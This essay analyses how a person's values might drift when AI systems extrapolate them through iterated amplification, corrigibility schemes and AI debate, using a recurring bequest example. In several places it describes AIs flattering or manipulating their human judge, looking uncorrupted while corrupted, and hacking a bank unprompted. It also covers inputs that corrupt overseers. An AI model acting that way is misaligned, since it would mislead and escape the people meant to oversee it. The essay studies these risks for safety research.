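A person who gives all her weight to closeness and none to the number of lives saved has weights (1, 0). A step with cosine similarity 0.99 turns the arrow by about 8 degrees and might give her the weights (0.99, 0.14). She has hardly changed, and anyone comparing her with her earlier self would probably approve. But after ten more steps of the same size in the same direction, the arrow has turned about 89 degrees in total and her weights are roughly (0.01, 1.00). She now cares almost entirely about the number of lives saved, even though each version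 of her had a similarity of 0.99 with the one before.

Similarity to the original falls much more slowly if each step turns the arrow in a random direction. With many considerations in play, one step might give a little more weight to gratitude and the next a little less to fairness. Each new arrow consists of 0.99 of the old one plus a sideways push of about 0.14. The pushes have no preferred direction, so on average they move the arrow neither towards nor away from the original, and each step multiplies the expected similarity by 0.99. After eleven steps it is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. The expected similarity takes about 69 random steps to fall to 0.5, whereas eight steps in a single direction are enough.

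Most real processes would presumably combine random movement with movement in a constant direction. Suppose that each step turns the arrow by 2 degrees at random and by half a degree in a fixed direction. The random part grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while the constant part grows in proportion to the number of steps. After sixteen steps, each has contributed about 8 degrees. After sixty-four, the constant part has contributed 32 degrees and the random part about 16. A bias shared by every step can therefore be too small to notice in any one of them and still determine where a long chain ends. Developers could reduce the noise by running the extrapolation many times and averaging the results, but this would not remove the bias.

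Experiments in which language models pass a text along a chain show a similar effect, though in texts rather than in anyone's values. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts as they moved from model to model, and reports that biases that could be negligible in a single output grow when models interact repeatedly. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) used chains of translation, for example between English and Thai, and found more degradation in longer chains. These results make it plausible that repeated processing by similar models pushes consistently in some direction, but they don't show how strong the push would be when a model extrapolates a person's preferences.

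The arrows, like a count of surviving concerns, don't show what caused a change. They give a change in a trivial preference the same weight as an equally large change in something she would never give up. They also represent each step as unaffected by her values at the time, whereas Gandhi becomes easier to persuade with every pill.

Nothing pulls the person's values back towards where they started, either. A commenter, Larks, thought this was the weakness of Armstrong's chain. On Larks's reading, extrapolated volition changes a person's ordinary desires to fit her desires about what to desire, so the wish to be more altruistic always wins. In reflective equilibrium, both kinds of desire can be revised. Armstrong 3 might notice that he cares far more about a child than about a mouse, and take this as a reason to doubt his principle of equal concern. Larks expected this method to change people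 less overall, which seems right as long as their particular judgements are still strong enough to count against the principle.

### Many starting points, few end points

In the comments, Armstrong suggested looking at the attractors of an extrapolation process, the states it tends to move towards and then stay in. If there are only a few, where a person ends up depends more on the process than on her initial values.

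*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* found attractors of this kind in its chains of texts. They were stronger for toxicity than for length, and they depended on the instructions, the model and its size as well as the initial text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes how a text can become trapped. Its chains applied the same instruction to a text 100 times. Each step made the text more structured, which made similarly structured output more likely at the next step. Because the instruction never varied, the experimenters could attribute systematic changes to the transmission process itself.

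But cousin_it offered Armstrong a more welcome explanation of convergence, which is that there might be an objective morality that people find when they think for long enough. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists a similar view among possible claims about the far future, that moral reflection reliably drives intelligent life towards some specific "higher" goal. Armstrong answered cousin_it with the case of ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors. He thought that this would certainly refute moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and that the process would clearly be flawed.

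Another commenter, gjm, asked why a small number of end points would be a problem. Most methods of searching for a best answer can start from infinitely many points but have only a limited number of acceptable end points, so there may be far fewer satisfactory moral views than first opinions. TheWakalix took Armstrong's worry to be that there was more than one end point, but Larks suggested that morality might allow several answers. If so, Armstrong's case doesn't refute moral realism, and a small number of end points does not by itself show that the process is faulty.

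Developers could get better evidence by changing the process, for example by using a different AI or presenting the arguments in a different order. If the end points change, the process is probably producing them. If they don't, it becomes more likely that they are defensible views that careful people tend to reach. Even then, the evidence isn't conclusive, since AIs trained on much the same text may share a bias.

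Suppose the optimistic explanation is correct. It takes about 43 yes-or-no questions to identify one of ten trillion equally likely starting points, and knowing which of a thousand attractors a person reached answers at most about ten of them on average. Most of what distinguished her from other people therefore has no effect on the result. If the process brings every judge to leave £20,000 to the hospice, whether she began at £5,000 or £95,000, that may well be the right amount, but a developer could have arrived at it without asking the woman anything.

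## Where the judge's values can change in iterated amplification

Armstrong's imaginary successors each chose the values of the next. In iterated amplification, a person and an AI together produce the next AI, then the person and that AI produce another. Each round may look fine to her at the time, so the worries about long chains of approved steps apply here too. But she can still correct mistakes, and Paul Christiano, who proposed the method, argues that if the AI wants her to correct it, errors will shrink from round to round.

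### Two rounds with the bequest

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Armstrong writes the loop as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the human judge, and A[n] is the AI after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is H working with many copies of A[n]. This team is slow and expensive, so developers train a faster AI, A[n+1], to reproduce what the team does. This step is called distillation. Copies of A[n+1] then help H in the next round.

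Suppose the woman with the bequest is H, and A[0] is a simple assistant that can look things up and do sums. She splits her question into smaller ones. One copy of A[0] finds that the hospice still needs £20,000 to keep its ward open, and another works out how many patients the charity treats for each £1,000. She decides for herself that she owes the nurses £15,000, so she leaves the hospice £35,000. She answers hundreds of other questions about gifts and promises in the same way, and developers train A[1] to imitate the whole process.

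In the second round she returns to the bequest, and copies of A[1] can now do more than look things up. She asks one of them how much she owes the nurses. It answers £5,000, because a small gift was enough to express thanks in most of the cases she worked through earlier. She finds this sensible, so she leaves the hospice £25,000, and A[2] learns from that decision.

The change from £35,000 to £25,000 isn't clearly a mistake, and the new figure may be closer to her considered judgement. But she weighed the debt herself in the first round, while in the second a model of her earlier decisions weighed it and she approved the result. After several more rounds, she may do little besides approve results.

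Christiano calls the ideal version of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, the woman can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. Each answer then comes from a copy of her, who can put questions to further copies, and so on down an endless tree. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, starts with a more practical case, in which a person has 15 minutes for a task and can pass parts of it to others. HCH is the limit when she can call on as many others as she likes. In 2016 Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

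Each copy has to pass on something easier than the question she received, because a tree in which everyone forwards the same question never answers it. A tree with ten levels, in which each copy has one day and can ask ten questions, contains about 1.1 billion copies, who do roughly three million years of thinking between them. When asked what such a tree could achieve, Christiano guessed that the copies could get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

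However, each copy has only one day to think. The woman took days to realize that she had been thinking of a debt of thanks. A copy who is halfway to that realization when her day ends can leave a note for the next copy, but only about the part she can put into words.

The definition may also fit more than one tree. Suppose the woman rejects the claim that closeness is favouritism if it comes from a stranger, but believes it if it comes from a copy of herself. An endless tree in which every copy makes the claim is then consistent, since each copy hears it from the copies below her and repeats it. A tree in which no copy makes the claim is also consistent, and both trees consist entirely of her. A reader put a more extreme case to Christiano, in which an answer brainwashes whoever receives it into giving the same answer. He agreed that HCH has no unique definition unless the questions eventually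 come to an end, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions. A tree with a bottom level avoids this problem, because the lowest copies have nobody to hear the claim from.

### The original judge and the living one

Armstrong's formula has the same H in every round. This would be accurate if developers took a perfect snapshot of the woman before training and used it each time. Yudkowsky has granted for the sake of argument that an exact imitation of a person would be exactly as aligned as the person. But nobody can make such a snapshot. Ought points out that we can't save a human's state of mind and resume from it later. Its workaround is to save the written notes and let different workers continue from them, which loses whatever the first worker knew but did not write down. Several people with different ideas of closeness may also contribute to an answer that the developers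 attribute to one judge.

If the judge is a living person, H needs a number as well:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(Hₙ, A[n]))

H₀ is the original judge, and H₁₀ is the woman after ten rounds of the AI's help. The help is partly meant to change her. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI called Arthur that does what its overseer, Hugh, would rate highly. Arthur could advise Hugh as he oversees, advise him on how to define a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor itself. This may well make Hugh a better judge, but it also gives Arthur some influence over what counts as better.

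A snapshot would stop the woman from changing, but her answers could still change. In round ten, she would receive different summaries from different assistants, and she might say £20,000 where she had once said £70,000. Whether the new figure represented her better would depend on the quality of the help.

### What the helpers don't know

An AI that receives only one part of a question may not be able to tell what matters about it. In Armstrong's example, an AI driving a virtuous person to an important meeting must decide whether to run over a pigeon. It needs to know whether the pigeon is an ordinary one in a city with far too many or the last male passenger pigeon. Developers could give every copy the full context, but then they lose the advantage of having copies work safely on small parts while only the top level keeps track of the whole. They could instead spell out every trade-off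 in advance, but Armstrong thinks this is as hard as the original problem of specifying human values.

Suppose the woman asks a copy how much the hospice needs. It reports the £20,000 for the ward but leaves out £3,000 that the nurses would like for a garden where families can sit, because nobody strictly needs a garden. If it had known about her mother, it might have mentioned the garden. She never hears about something she would have cared about, even though no AI has deceived her and she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

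Ought describes the same danger in general terms. Each worker does their best with what they can see and makes no obvious mistake, but failures go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole process. Ought suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data that other workers can examine. But those workers would also have to examine it in small pieces, and Ought suspects that a system that can't yet solve complex problems in small pieces may be unable to check itself that way either.

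A commenter on Armstrong's post saw an advantage in splitting questions into small, understandable tasks. People can inspect the tree of tasks, so they could isolate the moral questions and test them with special care. This seems right for plainly moral questions. But "How much does the hospice need?" looks like an accounting question, so a reviewer searching for moral questions would probably miss it.

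### A king and his ministers

In later rounds H can't read everything that bears on a decision, so she relies on copies of a very capable AI to summarise information and predict outcomes. Armstrong compares her to a king with all-seeing ministers. If the ministers agree to lie, the king can't escape the deception. But Armstrong thinks honest ministers are the more serious problem, because it is easy to manipulate people with strictly true statements and nobody has a clear definition of an informative summary. A bias that all the ministers share is enough to mislead the king even if they don't conspire, and copies of one AI are likely to share their biases.

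Armstrong claims that the ministers could push H to any decision, which is probably too strong if they tell the truth. It is hard to imagine an honest summary that would persuade the woman to leave everything to her brother's golf club. But much weaker influence would be enough to cause drift. If every summary begins with the number of lives the charity saves and mentions the nurses near the end, her figure may fall a little each time. Armstrong also considers that every way of summarising might change H's preferences. Velleman's objection to full information supports this, since no way of presenting the facts is neutral. If so, developers can't ask for a summary without influence and have to decide which influences are acceptable.

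### An answer about a cousin

People's values are also contradictory and incomplete, and H has to resolve the contradictions and fill the gaps as she goes. Armstrong expects her to do this more or less at random. She may drop a value because she chose not to endorse it, as a religious fanatic might drop doubt, or because it didn't occur to her at the key moment. If she endorses friendship and love without describing them in enough detail, the system may replace them with some empty ritual.

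The woman has never defined closeness. In the first round, a copy asks her whether a cousin in Canada counts as close. She says no, mainly because the cousin has been annoying her, but A[1] learns to judge closeness by geographic distance. In the second round, copies of A[1] apply this rule to hundreds of questions that she never sees.

People also settle their values by accident in ordinary life, but the woman could normally think again the next time her cousin wrote. In amplification, her answer becomes training data and shapes the help she gets when she reconsiders.

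Even a well-defined value can become unclear when H's understanding of the world changes, which Armstrong calls an ontological crisis. Suppose the hospice merges with a national organisation that runs forty wards and moves its nurses between them. The woman's loyalty to "her hospice" could now mean loyalty to the building, the nurses or the organisation. Whichever she picks, she will add something to her values, and a helpful AI will probably have suggested the options.

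### Selection for answers she accepts

Distillation also introduces errors. Armstrong expects them to be small but thinks their size should be determined by experiment. Even small errors can add up over many rounds if they are in the same direction.

Armstrong is more worried about what distillation might reproduce faithfully. Suppose several copies of A[n] work on a plan, and H stops them as soon as she sees a plan she likes. Distillation then favours AIs that quickly produce plans she accepts. Armstrong says that after a few more levels, these AIs will be extremely good at manipulating H, and she will be relying on them to detect the manipulation.

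This could happen even if no AI wants anything from the woman. Suppose one draft in ten flatters her, and she is twice as likely to accept a flattering draft as a plain one. If the next AI produces the two kinds in the proportions in which she accepted them, the odds of flattery double every round. Flattering drafts make up 18% after one round, 47% after three and 93% after seven. Real training may not reproduce these proportions as closely, and she may start to notice the flattery and dislike it.

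Looking for corrupted AIs doesn't clearly solve the problem, because it selects for AIs that look uncorrupted. Some of these will be uncorrupted, but Armstrong thinks it may be easier for a corrupted AI than for an honest one to appear "more saintly than the saints".

The judge can also introduce manipulation herself. Armstrong imagines an H who trusts her own judgement at the current level but not that of the judges at higher levels, who may be other people or later versions of her. She has her AIs find wording that will persuade those judges, and distillation passes this skill on to the next AI. Her motive need not be selfish. The woman might notice that her figure falls every round and ask the AI for reminders of her mother that would stop her later self from lowering it further. She would be trying to prevent drift, but in doing so she would teach the AI to manipulate her feelings.

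Armstrong thought both problems could be patched easily, and that the real danger was similar problems nobody had thought of. He described the process as a random walk through possible minds, with no reason to expect it to end somewhere good. This description seems too mild for selection, which pushes in the same direction every round.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Christiano hoped that each AI could help ensure that the next one is good. The human would check the first AI, that AI would check its successor, and so on. By induction, if the first AI is good and every good AI leads to another good one, they are all good.

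Armstrong objected that an AI may be good only because it can't do very much. For example, a spam filter with no influence over which messages people send or receive is perfectly safe. Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts, and P[n] the courses of action it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that some process could guarantee that if A[n] behaves well on T[n] using P[n], then so does A[n+1]. But A[n+1] will attempt the larger set of tasks T[n+1] with the wider choices in P[n+1], and its good behaviour on the old tasks doesn't show how it will behave there. A commenter on a later post of his gave the example of an AI that uses one watt and needs ten times as much power after each round. Nobody minds for several rounds, but after ten it needs 10 gigawatts. Similarly, a slight tendency to discount closeness could be harmless in an assistant that reads accounts but matter a great deal in one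 that drafts wills.

In that later post, Armstrong reported that Christiano's answer was to build the inductive step into the definition of alignment. Under this definition, an aligned AI takes no unaligned actions and also assesses the decisions of a more powerful AI in a way that preserves alignment, including the ability to make such assessments. Armstrong agreed that this property carries over, but he found it much less intuitive than ordinary good behaviour, because people now have to ensure that the first AI is good, that every successor it approves will be good, and that every successor those approve will be good too.

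He expected any definition of alignment to meet one of four fates:

- It doesn't carry over from one AI to the next.
- It carries over, but only because it already contains everything people value, so the induction achieves nothing.
- It carries over and does some work, but it is too narrow to be a good guide to what people value.
- It carries over and the result is good, but one or two rounds would have been enough.

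Armstrong thought the first three more likely than the last, and presented all this as intuition. A commenter replied that the list fits AIs that maximise some simple measure of value, and that the early AIs need not do that. An AI could want to help people while knowing that it doesn't know the best way, and keep asking them for many rounds until it had learned enough to act on its own view. This is close to Christiano's main answer.

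### A ravine instead of a balance beam

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano says he wants a corrigible AI, one that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed, clarify his preferences and remain in control of his resources. Such an AI doesn't need a complete copy of its user's values, because it is trying to help the user and keep her in charge.

Christiano expects corrigibility to be much more robust than copying values. An AI generally prefers successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of the judge's preferences, it will pass on the distortion, and its successor may add another. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share the *judge's* preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that she would want the rough version improved. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction,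 meaning that AIs that start close enough to it will move closer. He compares AIs that design their successors to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves, rather than along a balance beam.

He applies this to drift. As the team of human and AI copies becomes more powerful, its values may gradually change, but the team will keep trying to "correct and manage that drift" unless the change is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. He also thinks an AI can easily learn what it needs to know to be corrigible. It can predict that a person doesn't want it to lie to her, and that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off switch, without an accurate model of everything else she cares about.

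Corrigibility still requires some extrapolation. Christiano's AI acts on the user's short-term preferences, and *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* explains that these concern only the near future, but are the ones you would hold after long reflection. The post compares them to the move that the chess program AlphaZero chooses after an enormous search, rather than the first move it considers. So the AI has to estimate what the woman would conclude after long thought, though only about its next step.

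An invented example shows how the basin limits error. Suppose the AI's estimate of how much the woman wants to leave the hospice goes wrong by a further £2,000 in every round, always in the same direction. After 25 rounds it is wrong by £50,000. If the AI also removes half of its existing error each round, the total never exceeds £4,000. This doesn't require the AI to have been right at any point.

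But the calculation assumes that the woman's view stays the same. Suppose instead that the AI makes no new errors, but its help lowers the amount she wants to leave by £1,000 every round, starting from £70,000. Each round the AI closes half the gap between its estimate and her current view. After fifty rounds she wants to leave £20,000 and the AI's estimate is about £21,000. The estimate has never been more than £1,000 from her current view, but it is now £49,000 below the amount she originally wanted to leave.

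### Corrigible to whom?

In a 2018 discussion, Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the approach, asked Christiano whether the AI is corrigible to the original user, with her beliefs and values at the start, or to the current one. If it is corrigible to the original user, there is no basin of attraction, because once the AI has convinced her of something wrong, nothing pushes it back towards what she believed before. If it is corrigible to the current user, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing her beliefs and values. Christiano answered that it was definitely the current user.

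His partial defence was that a corrigible AI shouldn't try to change his values without his knowledge, because he would not want it to. If he asked the AI its aim in a conversation and it said it was trying to make him believe something, he could object and it would stop. To hide that aim, it would have to lie and keep the lie consistent through all his further questions, which would be a much more blatant failure.

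This works well against an AI that has a purpose to hide, but Dai then described one that doesn't. It openly offers to go through the most important arguments for and against valuing something, and it answers every question honestly. But it gives some types of moral argument too much weight, and it explains them so clearly that they are very convincing. The user can question it for as long as she likes without finding anything wrong. Dai also worried that many users have only a vague idea of how they would like their values to change, so the AI's habits would largely determine the result.

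A more recent defence of Christiano's idea runs into the same difficulty. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects iterated amplification as a route to powerful AI but keeps the idea that the AI should do what its supervisor would approve of. An AI that seeks the supervisor's future approval has a reason to brainwash her. If her present self assesses its plans, the plan to brainwash her gets a low score. The post compares this to Alex, who admires Hugh for his honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he won't trick Hugh into thinking him honest, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by the plan. The post leaves two problems open. No person could assess billions of plans, so the AI would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, and she couldn't assess plans she doesn't understand.

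Having the present judge assess the AI's plans seems to protect her from an AI that plans to change her. But it doesn't prevent unplanned changes, and after one occurs, the changed judge assesses the next plan.

Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't answer the open questions about how to protect against value drift caused by AI, though he thought them much less urgent than making AI corrigible. In another exchange with Dai, he granted that even if AIs stayed corrigible as they grew more capable, it would remain an important unsolved question whether people can avoid "value drift over the process of deliberation". He also found it plausible that shifts in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries have changed people's values, without their endorsement, more than AI will.

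The historical comparison is a fair reason not to treat AI as a unique source of drift. Schooling also changes people's values, but nobody presents the results as the considered judgement of people who never went to school. Developers who use amplification to find out what a particular judge would conclude do present the resulting values as that judge's considered judgement, so they need a better defence than that values have always changed.

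### Helpfulness in small pieces

Christiano's argument also requires the AI to learn corrigibility from a person and keep it, but his plan for protecting the judge makes this harder. Some inputs, such as a strangely compelling argument, might corrupt a person who reads them, and a powerful AI might produce one even by accident. Security amplification is an attempt to build a team that can be corrupted by fewer inputs than its individual members can. The main idea is to divide everything into pieces so small that no copy of the judge sees enough to be corrupted.

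Ought describes a method for this called meta-execution. A copy might see only "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". If she opens #2, she learns that it is a word starting with letter #4, and if she opens #4, she sees that it is R. She then gives instructions about what to do with the pieces. Nobody can talk her out of her loyalty to the hospice by showing her pieces this small, but she also can't tell from them that the question is about the hospice.

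Dai developed this objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), using translation as an analogy. A translator knows far more about a language than she can explain, and she can use that knowledge when she sees a whole sentence in context, but not when she sees only fragments. Dai suspects helpfulness is similar. When he tries to be corrigible himself, he builds a picture of the user, uses it to work out what the request means, and looks for a course of action that satisfies the request, respects the user's values and keeps her in control. He can't fully describe how he does any of this. An AI that learned helpfulness from fragments would probably be too literal and misread people without noticing.

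Christiano already knew that small pieces lose abilities, and he called the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. The hope is that after enough amplification the AI could learn the missing skills from outside sources, including people. Dai replied that the dilemma returns when the AI learns from people. If it learns in large chunks, it may corrupt them and learn from the corrupted versions, and if it learns in small chunks, it misses what it needs.

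Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would consider this wrong. Christiano counts this as a failure of competence, and would call the AI incorrigible only if it hid the hack because it knew that the user would otherwise correct it. He thinks a competent AI would probably avoid such mistakes, and that a single mistake wouldn't be severe enough to take it out of the basin. This distinction is reasonable for the bank hack, because the user eventually finds out and complains. But if an AI misunderstands what closeness means to the woman, and she gradually adopts its version, she may never have a complaint.

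The small pieces may not provide much security either. In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and *Prize for probable problems* records the results. Dai's post and the discussion around it won $5,000. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a system can be vulnerable even if none of its parts is. A system that passes instructions between its parts can very easily become able to carry out any computation. Hackers exploit this by stringing together harmless fragments of a program to make it do something its programmers never intended. A harmful input might use the copies of the judge in the same way. William Saunders added that copies who see less are less able to recognise an attack, so the system as a whole may be no more secure even if each copy is.

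Ideas can spread between the copies as well. Dai pointed out that short-lived copies have to leave each other messages to do the work of one person thinking for years. One copy might have a mistaken philosophical insight and pass it on. Averaging many runs wouldn't help if the judge is prone to that mistake, or becomes prone to it in such strange working conditions.

How much each copy should see therefore seems to be a dilemma, because larger pieces keep more of what the judge knows and cares about but also make it easier for arguments to change her. Whether any size is both safe and useful is an open question. Christiano lists, among the ways his plan might fail, the possibility that some important kinds of thinking are too big to learn safely and impossible to split safely.

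### Yudkowsky's objections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's summary of his objections in 2018. Overall, he objects that Christiano's proposal leaves many details open. Each of Christiano's replies seems to settle one question while making another difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky can't find a way to specify all the details at once that makes the whole scheme work. The size of the pieces illustrates this, since the answer to Dai is to make them larger and the answer to the corrupting argument is to make them smaller.

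Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI's early good behaviour is much evidence of how it will behave later. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the same principle once it is more intelligent and behave in extreme ways. He therefore wants a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano replies that the AI wouldn't be following an explicit principle that it could reconsider, because corrigibility would be part of how it reasons. He gives about a 50% chance of finding a clean concept that we can state in advance and that helps analyse AI systems. He also admits that learned corrigibility gives no protection if the learning itself goes wrong.

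*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a related argument using the analogy of a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake but must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The tests will expose leaks and drag, which you can fix. Once the ship passes every test, you need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to find the remaining faults. Similarly, the post argues, people will fix the faults they can see in an AI, but the most important ones will appear only after the AI has redesigned itself and thought hard about its own aims. The post concludes that this path is nearly certain to fail, but acknowledges that the estimate comes from imagining possible faults and making a gut judgement about how many there are.

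The comparison with the ship understates the difficulty for a judge's values in one respect. A leak remains a leak over time, whoever inspects the hull, but in amplification the woman decides what counts as a fault. By the later rounds, she may no longer consider it a fault for an AI to ignore closeness.

### Experiments with correct answers

The early experiments on amplification tested whether it works. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained AIs on problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program split up the questions in place of a human, so there was no person whose values could have changed. Ought tested whether people who each saw only a small part of a problem could solve it together. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues trained a model to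 summarise passages of a book and then summarise the summaries, with people judging the results. This resembles Armstrong's king, who depends on summaries of things he hasn't read, but the experiment measured the quality of the summaries, not their effect on the judges.

Corrigibility has had even less testing. Max Harms proposes making it an AI's only goal. Like Christiano, he expects almost-corrigible AIs to help people make them more corrigible. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Harms says that essentially no empirical work has followed: no benchmarks, no training runs and no papers testing the idea in practice. These experiments don't show whether a living judge's values would drift over many rounds, or whether a corrigible AI would notice.

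## Where the judge's values can change in debate

In amplification, the copies that help the judge all cooperate, so if they share a bias, none of them has a reason to point it out. Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing it.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

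Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) treats this as a weak point specific to debate, which may fail if persuading people of truths is no easier than persuading them of falsehoods. This assumption is harder to apply to preferences, because a false statement about what someone wants can become true once that person believes it.

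### One line through a tree of arguments

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* illustrates the game with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer and loses.

The judge has heard very little about either place. The full case for Bali would be a huge tree of every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply. But if Alaska's debater is good at predicting which arguments will win, it raised the passport because that was its best objection, and the failure of its best objection is evidence that the others would have failed too. "AI safety via debate" (Irving et al.) compares this to Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between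 strong players is evidence about which moves were good. Similarly, a debater who abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

In another possible version of the debate, Alaska's debater says that Bali is far too hot, and Bali's debater answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold." Alaska's debater then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and loses when Bali's debater points out that it is January.

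Unlike the month or the passport office's delivery times, the judge's taste in weather depends on her, and she may never have thought about it. If she is told that she prefers heat, finds this plausible and enjoys picking Bali, she may tell the next person who asks that she has always liked hot places. The opponent can object if there is evidence against this, for example that she came home early from Seville last August. If she has no settled preference, there may be no such evidence.

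Treating one line of debate as evidence about the whole tree also requires the judge to apply the same standard on every branch. The rules of Go guarantee this because the score is counted the same way whatever moves were played. A human judge who has just heard that closeness is favouritism may weigh the next consideration differently than she otherwise would. If the charity wins on that line, we learn less about what she would have decided after a debate about the nurses.

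### Informing a preference or changing it

How much the hospice needs to keep its ward open is a factual question. If a debater convinces the woman that it needs nothing, she is mistaken, because the accounts show a gap of £20,000. The opponent can direct her to the page that shows it.

How much she should leave to the hospice is a value question, and for an AI meant to represent her, the answer depends on what she cares about. A debater arguing for £20,000 can show her the accounts, which informs her existing preference, or get her to stop caring about closeness, which replaces it. The debater wins and earns the same reward either way.

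The judge also cannot check a value question against a document. The hospice's debater could tell her that she would have rejected the charity's argument a month ago. She might agree, and add that she was wrong a month ago. She would say the same thing if the charity's debater had helped her see something important.

Most real questions mix facts and values, and Irving and Askell note that people's values are entangled with many facts. "Does the hospice need the money more?" is partly a factual question, but the answer also depends on how the judge compares a ward in her town with treatment abroad.

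### When opposing pressure cancels

Suppose one debater defends giving the hospice £70,000 and the other defends giving it £20,000. The charity's debater repeats the claim about favouritism whenever the woman seems tired. The hospice's debater can point this out to her. If she dislikes being treated this way, the charity's debater loses, and training makes the tactic less common. Irving and colleagues propose a similar defence against an AI that tries to talk the judge into something dangerous. They would keep statements short, so that an attack probably takes several statements, and let the opponent win by exposing the attack.

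But the hospice's debater might do better by applying its own pressure, for example by saying that only a cold daughter would forget her mother's nurses. If the two appeals are equally strong, they may leave her about where the facts would have left her, but the rules don't ensure that they are. Training both debaters from the same model makes them equally skilled, though one side may still be easier to argue.

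In the bequest example, the charity's debater probably has the easier side, because they can state how many patients £1,000 will treat, while the case for the hospice rests partly on memories the woman has never put into words. If the charity's arguments lower the amount she would leave the hospice by £12,000 in each debate and the hospice's arguments raise it by £7,000, ten debates take it from £70,000 to £20,000. This happens even though the hospice's debater argues back every time and neither debater needs to lie.

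Irving and colleagues found a simple case of such an imbalance in an experiment with handwritten digits. Two AIs argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not show the blank space that would have ruled out an 8. The woman's debater has a similar problem if the rules reward evidence that is easy to state.

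The imbalance can also remove the opponent. Because debaters choose their own answers, they have no reason to keep defending one that loses. After enough training, both may open with £20,000, and neither will argue for the hospice. They would also agree if both had learned from the accounts that £20,000 was what she would want, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure represents her.

Developers could assign the sides instead. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) must defend their assigned statement to the end, and their instructions allow both reasoning and "persuasive rhetoric". Assigning sides would ensure that one debater keeps arguing for the hospice. But on factual questions, it rewards one AI for defending a falsehood, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid.

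### What the proofs assume about the judge

Several mathematical results support debate, and all of them replace the judge with something simpler. Irving and colleagues used an algorithm H that takes a question and the debaters' statements and quickly returns yes or no. Suppose Alice makes one statement *x* in favour of yes and Bob gives one reply *y*. With perfect play, Alice wins if

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

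Alice can say something about question *q* that makes the judge, H, answer yes whatever Bob replies. More rounds let the same judge settle harder questions. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If she is lying, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. With enough rounds, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

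H reads the whole exchange, so the formula allows for a judge who changes her mind during a debate. Her conclusion is the verdict, whether the debaters informed her or wore her down. In the proof, H is chosen to suit the problem. The proof therefore shows that a suitable judge exists for each problem, but doesn't show that any particular person is one. And because H stays the same from one debate to the next, the proof doesn't address whether to use the original judge, H₀, or the later one, H₁.

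Irving and colleagues also assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for arguments that a person could in principle check in full. It treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. In the simplest version, one AI writes out a long argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person checks only that step. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

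People don't always give the same answer, so another version treats each human answer as an independent random draw. Suppose an AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one as clearly flawed. It has to predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If its opponent objects, developers put the question to human raters, and the AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

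This handles noise, such as the changing answers about kidney patients in the experiment by Keswani and colleagues. It doesn't handle drift, because the probabilities behind the answers are fixed and no answer affects a later one. If those probabilities changed, a debater who predicted the original judge's answers would lose to one who predicted the current judge's.

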